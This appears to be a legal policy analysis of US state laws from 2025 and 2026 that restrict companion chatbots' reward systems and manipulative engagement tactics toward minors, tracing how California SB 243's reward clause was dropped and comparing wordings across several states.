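In January 2025, State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, whose successive versions appear in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025). One clause in an early text required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from rewarding minors at unpredictable times or after a varying "number of actions". The same clause required reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from pushing minors to engage more, use it more or reply more often. By March 28, Padilla had narrowed the bill to companion chatbots but extended this clause to users of all ages.

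The clause contained two bans, one on unpredictable rewards and one on encouraging engagement, which a later analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243*, lists separately. The first would not have covered XP that an app awards at a fixed rate, but the second could have, along with much else, perhaps even a companion's habit of ending each message with a question. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the clause to cover unsolicited messages such as "I miss you" (*SB 243 (Padilla)*, 2025). The committee also noted that Replika charges for partner and spouse status, which the clause didn't address.

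The Senate passed the bill 28 to 5 with the clause in it. Amendments on September 4 then removed both bans. The version that became law on October 13, 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), has no rule on rewards. The closest provision requires operators to remind known minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

It is unclear who wanted the clause removed. The California Legislature's floor analysis of the amended bill, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), lists several recent changes, including weaker notifications, the loss of independent audits, and exemptions for video games and smart speakers, but doesn't mention rewards. Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support over the amendments, but the reward clause was not among its four stated reasons. The Decoder's *California set to pass first US law on AI companion chatbots*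 reported the clause's removal and said that supporters saw the revised bill as a compromise that considered technical feasibility.

### Who opposed SB 243, and why

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to the reward clause. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), it argued that the clause restricted speech and would fail under the First Amendment. Such a restriction must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest. EFF doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify keeping all users, "especially adults", from experiencing chatbots in this way.

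This objection seems strong against the ban on encouraging engagement, since a regulator would have to read what the companion said to decide whether it broke the rule. It is weaker against the ban on unpredictable rewards, since a regulator could check the timing of points from an app's records without reading any conversation. The difference matters because, as the committee explains, courts apply their strictest test when enforcement depends on the content of a message and a more lenient one when it doesn't. The clause never became law, so no court has ruled on it.

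The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the clause. It wrote that companies had long used "variable reward" mechanisms elsewhere to increase engagement, often harming users' mental health and undermining their informed consent. The passage the committee quotes contains no evidence about companion apps.

A coalition of trade groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, also opposed the bill, but its July letter objected to other provisions. The coalition said the definition of a companion chatbot was too broad and asked whether a chatbot that ran mock job interviews would be "meeting a user's social needs". It called the audits costly and objected to private lawsuits because a company could be sued over a glitch that delayed a notice.

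The Assembly committee replied that "social needs" meant the kind of belonging people get from friends, partners and family, so a mock interview wouldn't normally count. It defended including general-purpose chatbots, saying people form intense attachments to those too. It also said audits stop companies from judging their own compliance. The coalition opposed both audits and lawsuits. The enacted law doesn't require audits, but it lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

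### The states that returned to rewards in 2026

The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) forbids operators from giving minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals with the intent to encourage increased engagement". The Iowa General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services* act and the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) use almost the same wording. All three rules take effect on July 1, 2027.

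The Idaho rule applies to rewards only if they are unpredictable, but two public descriptions of it omit this condition. Committee minutes from the Idaho Legislature (2026) record the sponsor, Senator Toews, saying the bill would prevent points and prize systems that encourage excessive use. KIVI-TV described a ban on rewards designed to prolong engagement. A parent could reasonably conclude from these descriptions that an app is no longer allowed to give a 15-year-old XP for chatting, though it probably still is.

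An earlier version of the Georgia General Assembly's bill, *S. B. 540* (2026), used the same sentence, referring to points at unpredictable intervals. The final version, *Senate Bill 540* (2026), requires operators to adopt reasonable measures against "variable or unpredictable rewards intended to increase engagement" and against soliciting purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Operators must also offer minors or their parents tools to limit "engagement features" and to disable relationship simulation. The Georgia Senate's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540 to Protect Children* (2026) announced in May that Governor Brian Kemp had signed the bill, which takes effect on July 1, 2027.

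Oregon's rule is the broadest of the five. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from giving minors, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise, a system of rewards or affirmations". The words "or otherwise" appear to cover fixed rewards too. The ban applies if the purpose is to reinforce behavior or maximize the time a minor spends with the companion. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the *Comparison Chart* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

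Penalties vary widely by state. Georgia counts each day as a separate violation for each user, with a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. An operator that knowingly broke the rule for 100 minors on each of 30 days would commit 3,000 violations and face up to $30 million in penalties. Iowa and Nebraska cap civil penalties at $500,000 per operator. The attorney general enforces the law in all three states. In Oregon, users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is higher, but they first have to show an injury, which could be difficult for a teenager whose only complaint is that the app awarded XP.

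### Washington's different approach

Washington's HB 2225, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027, deals mainly with what a companion says to minors. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version that came out of a House committee, lists "manipulative engagement techniques" that include prompting a minor to return for emotional support, giving excessive praise, discouraging breaks, and simulating loneliness or guilt when the minor wants to leave. The list doesn't include points, levels or streaks.

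The House version does include spending. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the corresponding words from a law firm's summary of the enacted law, "expenditures framed as necessary to maintain the relationship with the AI companion". This wording concerns how a purchase is pitched rather than its price. A button labeled "Upgrade to Pro" may be acceptable, but a character saying it will have to leave unless the user upgrades probably is not.

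Oregon's law goes further than Washington's in regulating points, although FPF's *The Rest of the West* calls Washington's approach to engagement significantly more expansive. Washington's law does cover more of what companions say in conversation, but Oregon's partly overlaps with it by also barring companions from simulating distress when a minor says goodbye.

The experiments on companion apps varied how the companion talked, not its levels, so they are more relevant to Washington's list than to a rule about points.

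### What would each wording reach?

A bill in Congress, the Conversational AI Services Act, would ban points awarded at unpredictable intervals, much as Idaho's law does. An amendment in South Dakota would have banned any points meant to raise engagement, whether predictable or not. Minnesota's bill SF 1857 lists "increased intimacy based on engagement or pay". That phrase describes levels that unlock closeness and the sale of relationship status better than any of the enacted laws do.

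*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the twelve states that had enacted companion-chatbot laws by September 1, 2026. South Dakota and Minnesota were not among them. The list predates California's further laws of September 2026 and New York's S9051B, which the governor signed on October 28.

The table applies each rule's wording to three features: XP at a fixed rate per message, a gacha draw for a rare card, and a romantic status that users pay for. No court has interpreted how these rules apply to companion apps, so the answers are interpretations of the text. They assume that the user is a minor and that the operator knows it.

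| Wording | Fixed XP per message | Gacha draw | Paid romantic status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points at unpredictable intervals (Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, federal bill) | Apparently not | Arguably | No |
| Variable or unpredictable rewards (Georgia) | Probably not | Yes, if meant to raise engagement | Only if the app presents payment as necessary to the relationship |
| Rewards on a variable schedule "or otherwise" (Oregon) | Yes, if meant to reinforce use or prolong it | Yes, on the same condition | Not under the reward rule |
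| Any points meant to raise engagement (South Dakota amendment) | Yes | Only if a card counts as points | No |
| Intimacy based on engagement or pay (Minnesota bill) | Only if the points unlock intimacy | Only if the prize is intimacy | Yes |
| Manipulative conversation and sales pitches (Washington) | No | Only if the pitch invokes the relationship | Only if the pitch invokes the relationship |

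The gacha column is uncertain for Idaho because its wording uses "intervals". Psychologists distinguish rewards that arrive after an unpredictable time from those that arrive after an unpredictable number of actions, and SB 243's abandoned clause named both. A rare card that might take three draws or 300 is the second kind, because it depends on the number of draws and the user decides when to make them. A court might well read "intervals" broadly enough to include it, but an operator could argue that the word refers only to time.

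Iowa's and Nebraska's definitions also don't specify who must find the reward unpredictable. Replika doesn't publish its level thresholds and Paradot doesn't explain its level-ups, so both would look unpredictable to a user even if the software follows a strict formula. If the user's view is what matters, some fixed systems would break the rule until the company published its formula. Publishing it would be easy and wouldn't change the incentive to keep talking.

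A small difference in wording between Idaho's and Georgia's rules affects how they treat Replika's seventh-day gift, which arrives on a predictable day but has surprise contents. Idaho's rule is about timing and seems to allow the gift, while Georgia's rule on "unpredictable rewards" seems to forbid it if the company intends it to increase engagement.

All five states' laws require intent, which Oregon's law calls "purpose". Intent shouldn't be hard to prove for a daily reward or a streak, since both are designed to bring users back. It is a little harder to prove for levels, because a company can say that they show how well the companion knows the user. A state would probably need internal documents to rebut that.

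The reward rules mostly don't cover paid romantic status, because a purchase isn't a reward. Georgia, Oregon and Washington separately restrict simulated romance with minors, whether or not anyone pays for it. Neither set of rules covers other paid statuses, such as mentor and sibling.

### Vague terms and a patchwork of rules

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) that phrases like "excessive praise" would leave companies guessing how to comply. It asked lawmakers for objective, testable requirements about specific product features. FPF similarly notes that Washington's undefined terms could cover many harmless interactions, including a reminder to continue a conversation.

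A rule about points is much closer to what Reason asks for, although Reason's own examples are disclosures and crisis protocols. An inspector can open an account, send 100 messages and record what the app awards. But a company can easily comply without making the companion any less demanding. For example, a character could stop awarding surprise gifts and still tell a 14-year-old that it gets lonely at night. Most of the states with a points rule therefore have good reason to restrict simulated emotional dependence too, as Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon do, even though such restrictions are vague.

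Reason also warned that special duties toward minors push companies to collect more personal information to find out who is a minor. The warning applies to the reward rules too, but more to Oregon's than to Iowa's. Iowa's rule covers users the operator knows or is reasonably certain are under 18. Oregon's also covers anyone the operator "has reason to believe" is a minor, which gives companies more cause to look for signs of age.

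The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is that one app may have to follow several overlapping sets of rules. FPF expects some companies to respond by adopting the strictest standard everywhere. For rewards, that would be Oregon's, so a company that wanted to offer teenagers the same product in every state would have to remove XP designed to prolong use. Shared wording reduces the problem, and Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have already moved towards it. KIVI-TV reports that a Google representative testified for Idaho's bill, saying it would establish consistent safety standards across the industry. Google's support also suggests that large companies don't find this version of the rule very burdensome.

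### Adults

None of the five reward rules protects adults. Replika is for adults only, so the rules would affect it only where Luka knew, or in some states should have known, that a user was under 18. SB 243's abandoned clause would have covered every user, and EFF objected to that breadth. Limiting a rule to minors makes it easier to defend but leaves out the adults studied in most research on dependence.

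General consumer law does cover adults. In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a complaint about Replika with the US Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive practices without a special law on chatbots. The complaint alleges deceptive marketing and a design that encourages emotional dependence. To find XP itself unfair, the commission would have to show that it causes substantial injury, that users can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to users or competition don't outweigh it. The setting that appears to hide a user's level would help Luka argue that users can avoid any injury. As for whether XP causes substantial injury, no experiment has yet isolated the effect of levels.
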